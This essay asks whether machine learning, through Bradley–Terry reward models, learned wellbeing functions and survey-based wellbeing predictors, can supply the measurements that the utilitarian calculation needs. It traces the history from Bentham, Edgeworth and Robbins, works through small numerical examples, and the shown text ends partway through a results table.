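# Can machine learning make utility calculable?

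## What a calculation of utility requires and why earlier attempts failed

Utilitarianism is the family of moral theories on which the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone it affects, with each person's good counting equally. Since the eighteenth century, some utilitarians have hoped to calculate the right act by assigning a number, called a *utility*, to how good each outcome is for each person, adding up the numbers, and choosing the act with the highest total. Writers have disagreed about what utility should measure. Jeremy Bentham and Francis Edgeworth meant pleasure, later economists mostly meant how well a person's preferences are satisfied, and survey researchers often use the satisfaction people report.

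Nobody has fully calculated utility, mainly because nobody knew how to obtain the numbers. Engineers now routinely train machine learning models on human judgements until the models can score almost any text, and some researchers think similar methods could make human wellbeing measurable. Whether this removes the old difficulties depends on what the calculation requires.

### One formula and four demands

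In its simplest form the utilitarian calculation is

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a) \sum_{i} u_i(s)$$

Here *a* is an act, *s* is an outcome that might follow, P(s | a) is the probability of that outcome if someone does *a*, and u_i(s) is the utility of the outcome for person *i*. The inner sum adds up everyone's utility for one outcome, and the outer sum adds these totals across all outcomes, weighting each by the probability of its outcome.

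To use the formula, someone must first measure each u_i, which means putting all the goods in a life, such as health, freedom and friendship, on one scale. Philosophers call this *commensuration*, and value pluralists, who hold that there are several basic goods, doubt that it is always possible. The measurements must also be comparable across people, because the inner sum counts a unit of one person's utility the same as a unit of anyone else's. Finally, someone must predict P for every outcome that matters, however far in the future.

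A small example shows why the need for comparison is easy to underrate. A town with two residents can put a library, a swimming pool or a car park on a plot of land. Utility here means satisfied preference.

| | Library | Pool | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 14 | 0 |

The library wins by a point. (If the library had only a 70% chance of getting its funding, with the car park as the fallback, its value would drop to 10.5 and the pool would win. That is the outer sum at work.)

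Suppose, though, that Ann's numbers lie on an *ordinal scale*, where only their order has meaning. They then show only that she ranks the library above the pool and the pool above the car park, and 10, 8 and 0 would show the same ranking. With those figures, the pool wins by 18 to 15. Totals of ordinal numbers are therefore meaningless, because they depend on which figures are chosen to represent the same ranking.

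On a *cardinal scale*, the sizes of the differences also have meaning. If the library, pool and car park score 10, 4 and 0 for Ann, her gain from car park to pool is two-thirds of her gain from pool to library, and scores of 10, 8 and 0 would misrepresent her preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to build such a scale from one person's choices among gambles, provided the choices are consistent. If Ann finds the pool exactly as good as a lottery with a 40% chance of the library and a 60% chance of the car park, the pool scores 4 on a scale from 0 to 10.

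But the ends of that scale are arbitrary. If we double all of Ben's numbers, they still describe every choice he would make, including choices between gambles, but the pool now beats the library by 24 to 20. Whether we should double them depends on how much Ben stands to gain compared with Ann. A judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's is an *interpersonal comparison*. The formula needs such comparisons only for gains and losses, because adding 100 to each of Ben's original numbers would leave the library one point ahead.

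### Bentham, Edgeworth and Robbins

Bentham set out his procedure in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). The value of a pleasure to a person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. An act also has *fecundity*, the chance that further pleasures follow the first, and *purity*, the chance that no pains follow it. Bentham's procedure is to sum the pleasures and pains for one person, repeat this for every person affected, and take the balance. This is very nearly the formula above, with certainty in place of P and the number of persons, which Bentham called extent, in place of the inner sum.

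Bentham's procedure has no unit of intensity and no way of finding one. To show that people already reason this way, he used the example of buying a landed estate. He wrote that buyers consider how long they will hold it, how certain they are to get it and how soon, but that the intensity of the pleasures it may bring "is never thought of". His example therefore omits the quantity that is hardest to measure. He expected people to keep the procedure in view, not to follow it strictly before every judgement. He was also not always confident that different people's happiness could be added. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) opens with a passage in which he remarks that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears".

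Critics repeatedly objected that pleasure had no unit. In 1871, an anonymous critic in the *Saturday Review* wrote that it conveys nothing to say the pleasure of a beefsteak is to that of a glass of beer as five to four. Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) proposed a unit called the *just perceivable increment*, the smallest rise in pleasure that a person can notice. Edgeworth treated all such increments as equal, whoever felt them, but conceded that this equality was "incapable of proof". He thought that a census could count people and a clock could measure time, but that measuring intensity presented "peculiar difficulties". To make the idea precise, he imagined a *hedonimeter*, a machine that would continuously plot the intensity of one person's pleasure over time. The area under the curve between two moments would give the person's total happiness over that period.

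Edgeworth had no such machine, but he did answer the objection that we only infer other people's pleasures and never feel them. He argued that many observations with a poor instrument can be as accurate as a few with a good one. This is true when the errors are random, but averaging does not correct an instrument that reads too high or too low for a whole class of people. Such an error would matter, because Edgeworth held that people differ in their capacity for pleasure and that those with more of it should receive more of the means to happiness. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) traces this view to his attempt to ground utilitarianism in evolutionary biology and in psychophysics, the study of how sensation varies with its physical cause.

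In his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparisons of satisfaction between people can't be tested. He was attacking an argument that most English economists then accepted: an extra pound matters less to a person the more he already has, so moving a pound from rich to poor raises total utility. Robbins accepted that one person's preferences can be ranked. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A or watch what A does. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking doesn't help, since each may claim to have more, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction. Robbins wrote that if a man insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, nobody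 could show him to be wrong.

Robbins did not want people to stop comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. He thought that treating citizens as equally capable of satisfaction was a convenient convention for public finance, but he objected to economists presenting it as a finding. He called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender" in his 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997 reprint).

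According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, most economists nevertheless came to accept Robbins's position after the 1930s, when the discipline rebuilt its theory of demand on ordinal preferences. These give only the order in which a person ranks options, so they cannot be added up across people. Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of plausible conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen concluded from this that rankings contain too little information for satisfactory social decisions. Some economists rejected the ordinal approach, including Ng (1997), who argued for happiness, cardinal utility and interpersonal comparison together. Robbins's argument also leaves open whether some other test could settle a comparison between people,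 because he ruled out only the tests he could think of.

### What a trained model would supply

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers collect examples with known answers, compare the model's answers with these, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the model gives usable answers for cases outside its examples. It learns whatever patterns the examples contain, including ones nobody intended.

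The examples used to train a *reward model* are choices. *Annotators*, people who judge examples for a developer, typically see two outputs and mark the better one. Developers assume that the annotator assigned an unobserved reward to each output, as *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) explains, and they choose the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a choice depends on the difference between the two rewards. The trained reward model gives any output a single score, which developers use to train chatbots.

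A *wellbeing predictor* is trained on facts about people, such as income or health, paired with their answers to a question about how their lives are going. It then estimates the answers of people who weren't asked. Some researchers also train *wellbeing functions*, which score a described situation by how good or pleasant it is. A *world model* is trained on sequences of events, each consisting of a situation, an act, and what happened next.

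| Demand | What machine learning offers | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Measure each u_i | Wellbeing predictors, reward models | Survey answers, annotators' choices |
| One number for all goods | The single score of a reward model or wellbeing function | Overall verdicts on whole outputs or situations |
| Compare u across persons | One scale, fitted to everybody's data at once | Pooled answers or choices |
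| Predict P | World models | Records of what followed which acts |

The third row differs from the others because the comparison between Ann and Ben is a by-product of pooling their data. No system exists specifically to make it.

### Two views of what this achieves

Optimists hope that learning from data can replace the instrument that Edgeworth could only imagine. Joel Lehman, an AI researcher, and Amanda Ngo, a coach who formerly worked on AI products, defend a cautious form of this view in The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*. They see "no fundamental obstacle" to joining the science of wellbeing with machine learning. They grant that there is no agreed theory of wellbeing, but argue that people have always managed to live well without one and that many of the ingredients, such as close relationships and meaningful work, are widely agreed on. Imperfect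 measures of these already exist, but cost and the difficulty of capturing context have held them back. The quality of a friendship, for example, is much harder to record than minutes spent on a website. Language models can help because they can interview people and infer emotions from what people write, though Lehman and Ngo acknowledge caveats. For effects that take decades to appear, they propose training on long-running studies and on short-term signs that research has linked to long-term wellbeing.

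They want many measures side by side, with none becoming a direct target of optimisation, because a measure that left out autonomy could produce systems that make people content by taking decisions away from them. The essay therefore supports using machines to help measure wellbeing, but not maximising a total. Leike and colleagues went further in 2018, claiming that their method of learning rewards was neutral between ethical outlooks, given enough feedback. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) quotes and questions that claim.

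Lambert and colleagues trace a line from Bentham to present-day reward models and list the assumptions developers make, including that all preferences can be measured and that one model can represent many people by aggregating and comparing their utilities. On this sceptical view, the old questions are still open, and developers settle them when they decide whom to hire as annotators, what instructions to give them and how to pool their answers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem justifies a numerical utility only under conditions that annotators' preferences often fail to meet, because those preferences shift and depend on context. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that standard reward learning can behave like a "hidden social welfare function", an unstated rule for combining individual utilities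 into one number for the group.

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, goes further and likens any program that learns by maximising reward to a hedonistic act utilitarian, someone who judges each act by the pleasure it produces. The likeness holds for the outer sum, since both maximise an expected quantity, but not for the inner one, since a reward is a single signal to a single program and includes other people's good only if a designer has put it there. This weakens her comparison but strengthens her other point, that whoever designs the reward makes the moral choice.

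### What evidence would count

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with human choices held out of its training, but a high score on this test will not decide between these views. Lambert and colleagues found that the literature up to 2023 reported agreement of roughly 60 to 75%, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cautions that even high accuracy on familiar kinds of comparison does not guarantee good results in use. The deeper problem is that Ben's original numbers and his doubled numbers predict his choices equally well, so no developer can determine from data about his own choices, however much there is, which set to add to Ann's.

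Agreement between methods that could have disagreed would support the hopeful view. If choices, survey answers and later behaviour all implied the same relative sizes of gain, even when developers changed the annotators or reworded the questions, the result would be hard to dismiss as an artefact of the data. The support would be stronger if a model predicted which changes people would be glad of and they confirmed this after living with them. Comparisons between people are harder to support, because someone would have to find an observation that would differ depending on whether each of Ben's units is worth one of Ann's or two, and explain why that observation bears on utility and is not, as Robbins would say, a test of blood.

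The sceptical view would be stronger if models that fit the same data equally well ranked acts differently, or if rankings flipped when a developer swapped one defensible pool of annotators for another. Some evidence already supports it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes results in which an optimally trained simple linear reward model scores option b above option a although every annotator chose a. This counts against treating a learned score as a neutral summary of what people want, but it concerns one restricted class of models and does not show that utility cannot be measured.

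Prediction is the requirement least open to sceptical objection, because a forecast of an act's consequences is a factual claim that anyone can check by waiting, at least in the near term. Edgeworth's sum, however, included all sentient beings and extended into the infinite future.

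## Learning a utility scale from human comparisons

The utilitarian formula requires a number for how good each outcome is for each person. Developers rarely ask annotators for that number directly, because one annotator's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5, and the same annotator may grow stricter over an afternoon. It is easier to say which of two options is better, so developers usually collect these choices and infer the numbers from them.

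Researchers who train wellbeing functions use "utility" to mean pleasure, while developers who train reward models for chatbots use it to mean something closer to satisfied preference. Both use the same mathematics.

### From choices to scores

Suppose Ann, from the earlier example, compares the library with the pool on 100 different days and picks the library on 73 of them. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects such choices to scores by a formula:

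$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of options A and B, the left-hand side is the probability that the annotator picks A over B, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being picked. The higher-scoring option's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. The gap can also be calculated from the choices, since it equals the natural logarithm of the odds of picking the higher-scoring option. Ann's odds of picking the library over the pool are 73 to 27, so the library scores about one point more.

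A developer with thousands of options cannot do this pair by pair, because most pairs come up only once. Instead, the developer trains a neural network that reads a description of an option and produces a score. The training procedure computes a penalty, called the loss, for every recorded choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.69 if the network gives both options the same score, 0.31 if it scores the chosen option one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores the rejected option one point higher. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss.

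Each choice pushes the chosen option's score up and the other's down, with a force equal to the probability the network had given to the option that wasn't chosen. Surprising choices therefore move the scores much more than expected ones do. In Ann's case the forces balance when the gap is 1, because 73 choices pushing one way with a force of 0.27 each cancel 27 choices pushing the other way with a force of 0.73 each. Because the network works from descriptions, after training it can also score options that no annotator has compared, provided they resemble the ones it was trained on.

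The Bradley–Terry model also makes predictions that can fail. If Ann picks the library over the pool 73% of the time, and the pool over the car park 73% of the time, each gap in score is 1. The gaps add up to 2, so the model predicts she will pick the library over the car park 88% of the time. Some patterns of choice fit no set of scores. If she picked the library over the pool, the pool over the car park and the car park over the library, each two times out of three, the model's best fit would give all three the same score and predict an even split for every pair. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists such circular preferences among the ways complicated judgements break the conditions for a numerical utility.

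### Two wellbeing functions

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues were the first to use this method to score the pleasantness of everyday situations, in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). They built a set of moral test questions called ETHICS, with one part for each of several moral theories. For the utilitarian part, they wanted a function that would score the pleasantness of any briefly described situation. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, to write and rank situations. In one pair, the narrator goes on a first date. Her mother insists on text messages during the date in the more pleasant version, and on coming along in the less pleasant one.

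Seven other workers then ranked each pair again, and the researchers kept a set of situations only if a majority agreed with every comparison in it. This left about 23,000 pairs. The best language model they trained ranked 81.9% of ordinary test pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of that success came from vocabulary. A crude model that averaged the meanings of the words and ignored their order reached 67.9%. To remove such shortcuts, Hendrycks and his co-authors built a harder test from the pairs that were hardest for two small models. On these pairs the best model's accuracy fell to 67.4%, and the crude model did worse than guessing. GPT-3, a larger model that was given only a handful of sample ratings, scored 73.7% on the ordinary test and 64.8% on the hard one. It had evidently learned much of what people find pleasant from its general training text.

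Two years later, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) did the same for video in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*. They took 26,670 clips from Reddit and Instagram, averaging 14 seconds each, and removed the sound so that music would not affect the mood. Annotators, most of whom lived in the United States, saw two clips at a time. The researchers asked them which clip other workers on the site would find more pleasant, told them to use their own view if uncertain, and suggested imagining that they were there.

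Annotators could say that they preferred a clip strongly or slightly, but the training procedure used only the direction of the preference, so the loss did not include the study's only direct measure of intensity. The researchers also discarded every pair on which fewer than eight of nine annotators agreed.

The best model ranked 86.7% of test pairs correctly. Much of this accuracy came from earlier training on recognising human actions, since the same model without that training ranked only 63.4% correctly. On lists of three or four clips, it got the whole order right 44.6% of the time. If its errors had been independent and the pairs equally hard, it would have ordered about 75% of the three-clip lists correctly, so the lists probably contained harder comparisons.

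In a separate task, annotators marked which of 27 emotions each clip made them feel. A weighted sum of those emotions predicted 89.6% of the pleasantness rankings. This gives the scores some independent support, although workers on the same site did both tasks.

These two functions and the networks behind them are no longer used, but the loss function still is. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook still opens its chapter on reward models with Bradley–Terry. According to Lambert's lecture, developers sometimes collect graded preferences, but almost all of them reduce these to a chosen and a rejected answer before training. However, annotators now mostly compare two replies from a chatbot, and one score has to cover helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and whatever else influenced them. In 2025, Mazeika and others also applied the method to language models themselves, fitting utilities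 to the models' choices between described outcomes. Those utilities describe the models' choices and do not measure anyone's pleasure.

### What the trolley scores measure

Dan Hendrycks, who led the 2020 study, later used some of its scores in the *Happiness* chapter of his textbook, *AI Safety Book*. The chapter considers how an AI system might compare acts by their effects on human wellbeing, using the trolley problem as an example. A train is heading towards three people, and a lever would send it down another track, where it would hit one. The description ending "I pull the lever" scores −4.6, and the one ending "I don't pull the lever" scores −7.9. The chapter concludes that, according to the estimated function, pulling the lever increases wellbeing.

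Under the logistic loss used to train the network, the gap of 3.3 corresponds to a probability of 96%. This is closer to a degree of confidence that a consensus would find the first situation more pleasant than to the share of raters who would, because the training data contained only one ranking per pair and the researchers had removed the contested cases. *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks* (Huang and Yuan, 2023) points out that networks that are good at picking the right answer often give probabilities that don't match real frequencies, so even reading the 96% as confidence needs care.

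A more basic problem is that the score describes only the pleasure of the person in the scenario. Hendrycks and colleagues told their annotators to rank situations by how pleasant they were for that person, from the point of view of a typical American. In the trolley descriptions, that person is the narrator standing beside the lever, so the four people on the tracks count only as part of the narrator's experience. The scores therefore estimate that killing one person to save three is less unpleasant for the bystander than watching three people die. This may well be true, but it leaves out the four people's own welfare, which is nearly all of what a utilitarian would want to count.

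Other scores from the same network confirm that it does not track total welfare.

| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| I won $100,000. | 15.2 |
| I won $101,101. | 11.5 |
| I saved 1,000,000 people's lives today. | 9.3 |
| I saved 1,000 people's lives today. | 8.8 |
| My cup is half full. | 0.2 |
| My cup is half empty. | −1.7 |
| I saw lots of starving people in Nigeria. | −7.8 |
| I saw a starving young child in Nigeria. | −10.9 |

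If the trolley scores measured total welfare, and only the deaths mattered, then two extra deaths would lower the score by 3.3 points, or 1.65 points each. Saving a million people instead of a thousand should then add more than 1.6 million points, but it adds only about half a point. Half a point could be a reasonable estimate of how the rescuer feels, since someone who has saved a thousand people is probably already close to as elated as a person can be.

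The lottery scores make no sense however they are interpreted, because the gap of 3.7 implies that 98% of people would rather win the smaller prize. Hendrycks and colleagues call this result absurd and also report that the network gave the death of everyone on Earth a higher score than a severe car accident. They present the cup scores as a framing error because the two sentences describe the same cup. That criticism is right if the function is meant to score states of the world, but annotators might find one sentence more pleasant to imagine than the other.

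A developer could get closer to the formula by writing a separate description for each person affected, scoring each description and adding up the scores. The sum would then include the people on the tracks. This method would also give everyone in the same situation the same utility, because the annotators judged for a typical person. It would also need a score for being dead.

The chapter acknowledges that existing wellbeing functions work only in narrow domains. It also proposes that a separate model could use them to score an agent's planned acts and penalise any that fall below a threshold. This use is less demanding because the filter has to rank acts reliably near the threshold, but its scores don't have to add up to a meaningful total.

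### Which features of a score the choices determine

Even without such errors, people's choices would not fully determine a network's scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged, so we can't tell from people's choices where zero should be on the scale. With chatbots, annotators compare only answers to the same question, so a developer could add a different constant to the scores for each question without changing any prediction. A reply that scores 6 on one question may therefore be no better than a reply that scores 2 on another. This matters less for the utilitarian formula than it might seem, because the formula needs only gains and losses.

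The unit is a more serious difficulty. If Ann chose with perfect consistency, her choices would show only the order of her preferences, and scores of 10, 4 and 0 would fit them as well as 10, 8 and 0. The Bradley–Terry model can estimate the sizes of the differences because people are inconsistent. It assumes that an annotator feels some utility for each option, and that random noise disturbs the comparison and reverses small differences more often than large ones. The amount of noise sets the unit of the scale.

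The Bradley–Terry model treats two differences in utility as equal if people detect them equally often, much as Edgeworth treated just perceivable increments of pleasure as equal. Like Edgeworth, developers cannot prove this equality, because they infer how strongly people prefer an option from how consistently people choose it, and have no separate way to observe the strength of the preference.

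This reading has some merit, because when someone compares two clips of kittens, or two similar meals, a larger difference in pleasure is probably easier to notice. Problems arise when one model combines comparisons of different kinds. Nearly everyone would take £21 over £20, and nearly everyone would take a cure over a fatal illness, so the choice frequencies are almost the same even though far more is at stake in the second choice. People can also agonise over two job offers and split evenly between them, although the decision will shape their lives.

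This reading causes a further problem when different people's scores are added. Suppose Ann picks the library over the pool 73% of the time and Ben picks the pool over the library 95% of the time. The score gap is 1 for Ann and almost 3 for Ben, so a simple sum favours the pool. But Ben may just be more careful or less tired. If the noise in his judgements is a third of hers, their preferences could be equally strong. The data determine only the ratio of utility to noise, so the sum gives extra weight to whoever answers more consistently. When a developer pools comparisons from many annotators, disagreement between people also looks like noise within one person.

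The assumed shape of the noise matters too. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) sets out a general family of such models, in which logistic noise gives Bradley–Terry and Gaussian noise gives the older Thurstone–Mosteller model. The two hardly differ for small gaps in utility. If people prefer B to A 73% of the time and C to B 73% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that they will prefer C to A 88% of the time, and the Gaussian model predicts 89%. Across five such steps, Bradley–Terry predicts that someone will pick the worse option about once in 150 choices, and the Gaussian model predicts about once in 1,000. Developers rarely have enough repeated choices to distinguish these rates, so their estimates of large gaps depend on which model they use.

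Filtering comparisons by annotator agreement makes it even harder to learn a unit of utility. A comparison that splits annotators almost evenly is the closest thing in the data to Edgeworth's barely noticeable step, and Mazeika and colleagues discarded all such pairs. For each remaining pair, the recorded answer always favors the same option. A network that ranks all of these pairs correctly can lower its loss further by doubling every score, and nothing in the choices limits how large the scores can grow. The final unit then depends partly on when the developer stops training and how the network is built.

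Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out in 2023 how much each kind of data can reveal about a reward. Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the options, whereas comparisons with logistic noise of a known size determine the reward up to an added constant. Preferences among gambles determine everything except the zero and the unit, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had found for a single person. Skalse and colleagues call a reward partially identifiable when the data narrow it down but do not fully determine it. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same choice. A scale can therefore be good enough for choosing between two chatbot replies but useless for adding up utilities.

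All of these results assume that the form of people's errors is known. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 why some such assumption is necessary. A person who pursues a goal perfectly behaves the same as a person who has the opposite goal and always picks the worst means to it, so no amount of behaviour can distinguish them. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because some absurd combinations of goal and error are about as simple as the sensible one.

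Milder errors are the practical threat, since nobody believes that people systematically choose what they like least. If annotators choose the longer of two answers because length looks like effort, their choices could mean that they value length or that they misjudge quality, and a developer must decide which. The Bradley–Terry model treats every systematic tendency as a preference and only random variation around it as error.

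### What accuracy can and cannot show

The 60 to 75% agreement that Lambert and colleagues found in the literature on reward models up to 2023 is not comparable with the 82% and 87% of the two wellbeing functions, because the wellbeing researchers had removed the pairs on which annotators disagreed. If annotators split 73 to 27 on every pair, a model that always picks the majority's choice will agree with individual annotators 73% of the time, and no model can do better without knowing which annotator is answering.

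Scores on public tests also depend on the pairs that the testers choose. RewardBench 2, which a group including Lambert released in 2025, replaced the easier RewardBench. Reward models scored an average of about 20 points lower on the new test, partly because they had to pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two. A single accuracy figure for current reward models would therefore mean little without a description of the test. Lambert calls accuracy on such benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy", since developers train a reward model to predict preferences but want it to produce a good chatbot.

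A worse defect for measuring utility is that accuracy depends only on which option scores higher. Changing the sizes of the gaps between scores does not affect accuracy as long as the order stays the same. Even perfect accuracy would show only that a model's scores form a good ordinal scale.

A better test is whether the predicted probabilities match how often people choose each option. Among pairs with a predicted preference of 73%, about 73% of new choices should favour the option with the higher score. A model that passed this test on many kinds of comparison would have learned the right gaps between scores in the Bradley–Terry sense. Showing that those gaps are differences in pleasure would still require a separate argument.

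Ge and colleagues prove that predicting choices and recovering utilities are different tasks. They study linear utility functions, which score an option by giving each of its features a weight. When choices contain no noise, a program can learn to predict further choices from a manageable number of examples, but for many collections of pairs, no method can recover the weights with similar efficiency. For example, if one option in every pair is better for both health and freedom, any positive weights on health and freedom will predict every choice correctly, so the choices are not enough to determine the weights.

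The other main result is more hopeful. A program that can choose its own questions can recover the weights efficiently, even when the answers are noisy. For example, it can offer a little more health for a little less freedom and adjust the amounts until the person's choice changes. Developers have some control over which pairs annotators see, so they could in principle choose informative ones. However, the proof assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features the developer already knows.

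### Asking annotators what an improvement is worth

If choices do not reveal how strongly people prefer one answer to another, a developer could ask them directly. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proposes asking annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Economists have long used such questions to value things without a market price.

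Their case for a new kind of data starts with a theorem that no training method can always find the best available chatbot if its data records only which answer wins. Suppose one chatbot gives safer medical advice and another writes a better-spelled letter. Two developers agree on which answer is better in each case, but one cares more about the medical advice and the other about the letter. If annotators record only which answer wins, both developers end up with identical data. Any training method must then give them the same chatbot, which will be the wrong choice for one of them.

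The proof assumes that recorded choices are noiseless, in which case they reveal only the order of preferences. A defender of Bradley–Terry could reply that real choices are noisy, and that how often people choose one option over another indicates how strongly they prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum answer that frequency does not track importance, because people would reject a spelling mistake and a dangerous medical error about equally often. They add that real datasets usually contain one comparison per pair, which cannot reveal a frequency. This second objection is weaker because a network can pool similar pairs, but pooling would not make frequency track importance.

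In their method, each annotator states an amount *w* for moving from one answer to the other, and the developer trains the scores to minimise

$$\big(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}} - w\big)^2$$

The gap between two scores now estimates a sum of money instead of log odds. According to a second theorem, this procedure always finds the best available chatbot when it has accurate amounts for every pair. The theorem holds only if utility is linear in money, meaning each extra pound is worth the same to the annotator as the one before.

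To try this out, Whitfill and Slocum collected amounts from five annotators on more than 25,000 pairs of answers. According to the annotators, naming an amount made each judgement only about 6 to 10% slower. The most informative experiment compared two chatbots that differed on just three questions, few enough for an annotator to judge each chatbot as a whole. The annotators also compared the answers one by one, both by choosing and by naming amounts. Training on the amounts favoured the chatbot that the annotator preferred overall in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. (They add up to more than 100% because either method counted as right when an annotator was indifferent.)

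This is evidence that stated amounts contain information about strength of preference that bare choices lack. The annotators' overall verdicts could have contradicted the sum of their amounts, but they mostly agreed with it. However, the evidence only concerns each annotator's consistency with themselves, and only on small matters.

The results from full-scale training are more modest. On held-out pairs, the chatbot trained on amounts produced the preferred answer 51.6% of the time and the one trained on choices 51.1%, both barely above chance. Weighting the pairs by the stated amounts widened the gap, with scores of 56.7% and 52.8%. On questions of style, the chatbot trained on choices did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%. That fits the method's aim of giving up some trivial improvements to gain important ones.

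Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts refute Bradley–Terry, because their distribution across all pairs is more sharply peaked than a logistic distribution. This argument fails because Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise in judging any one pair, but assumes nothing about how differences in quality are spread across a dataset.

The amounts were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that collecting real money would be better, and suggest choices among lotteries as another source of cardinal data. Treating utility as linear in money is a fair approximation for one person and small sums, because paying £2 rather than £1 for a better answer hardly changes how much the next pound matters. The approximation fails for the goods that utilitarians care about most, such as sight or freedom, because what a person would pay to keep them depends on how much money she has.

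Willingness to pay is also an unreliable way to compare utility between people. The amount someone will pay for a small improvement is roughly the gain in utility divided by the utility of one more pound to that person. Suppose that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption in economics, and that Ben is ten times as rich as Ann. If Ann would pay £5 for a small gain in utility, Ben would pay £50 for the same gain. Adding up their amounts would give Ben's gain ten times the weight of Ann's.

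Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's figures by the standard deviation of that annotator's answers before combining them. This gives everyone the same spread and removes the advantage of the rich. They justify it with a theorem that multiplying a utility function by a constant changes nothing. The theorem covers a single preference, and they state that they aim to serve only one, the developer's. When a developer pools five annotators and divides each one's figures by a different number, their relative weights change, just as doubling Ben's numbers changed the town's decision. If Ann relies on the chatbot for medical advice and Ben uses it for jokes, equal spreads will make her most important answer and his funniest joke count about equally.

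## Predicting how satisfied people say they are

Wellbeing predictors learn from survey answers rather than from choices, as reward models do. In these surveys, people usually rate their satisfaction with life as a whole on a scale of about ten points. Utility here means reported satisfaction. If the predictors worked well, a government could use them to get a candidate value for each u_i in the utilitarian formula, even for people nobody had interviewed.

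### Training and testing a predictor

Researchers start with a survey that asks people how satisfied they are, along with many other questions about income, health, marriage, work and so on. They train a model on most of these people, typically 80%. They then use it to predict how satisfied the rest said they were from their other answers, and compare the predictions with what those people actually said. Without this last step, a flexible model could look accurate just by memorising its examples.

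The simplest model is a linear regression, which adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each fact about a person. It can't learn that unemployment matters more at 45 than at 20 unless the researcher builds that possibility in. A regression tree can learn this without being set up for it. It splits the sample in two using the variable and cutoff that most reduce the error, splits each part again in the same way, and then predicts the average answer in each small group. A single tree follows the quirks of its sample too closely, so researchers combine many. A random forest averages the predictions of perhaps a thousand trees, each grown from a different random draw of people and variables. Gradient boosting grows the trees in sequence, with each new tree fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left.

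Researchers usually measure success by R-squared, the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here y_i is a person's answer, ŷ_i is the prediction, and ȳ is the average answer. A model that predicts the average for everyone scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. Another measure, the mean absolute error, is the average size of the difference between prediction and answer, in points on the survey's scale.

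R-squared can make a model sound more accurate than it is, because it is based on squared errors. In the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, satisfaction ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Always guessing the average would give a typical error of that size. A model with an R-squared of 0.30 lowers the error to 1.9 points, a cut of only 16%. If ratings and predictions followed bell curves, this model would correctly pick the more satisfied of two random people about 68% of the time.

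### A million survey answers

Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, using representative samples of more than a million people in Germany, the UK and the US, surveyed between 2010 and 2018. In a 2023 working paper with the same title, they stressed that they were predicting answers and made no claim about the feelings behind them.

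They first gave each model a short list of standard facts, including age, sex, income, health, marital status and employment. Then they gave it nearly all the survey variables, 67 in the American data and around 450 in the German and British data. They left out questions about happiness, mental health and satisfaction with particular parts of life, because these come close to measuring overall life satisfaction. The table shows R-squared for people who were not in the training data.

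| Survey | Short list, regression | Short list, boosting | Long list, regression | Long list, boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| UK | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| US | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

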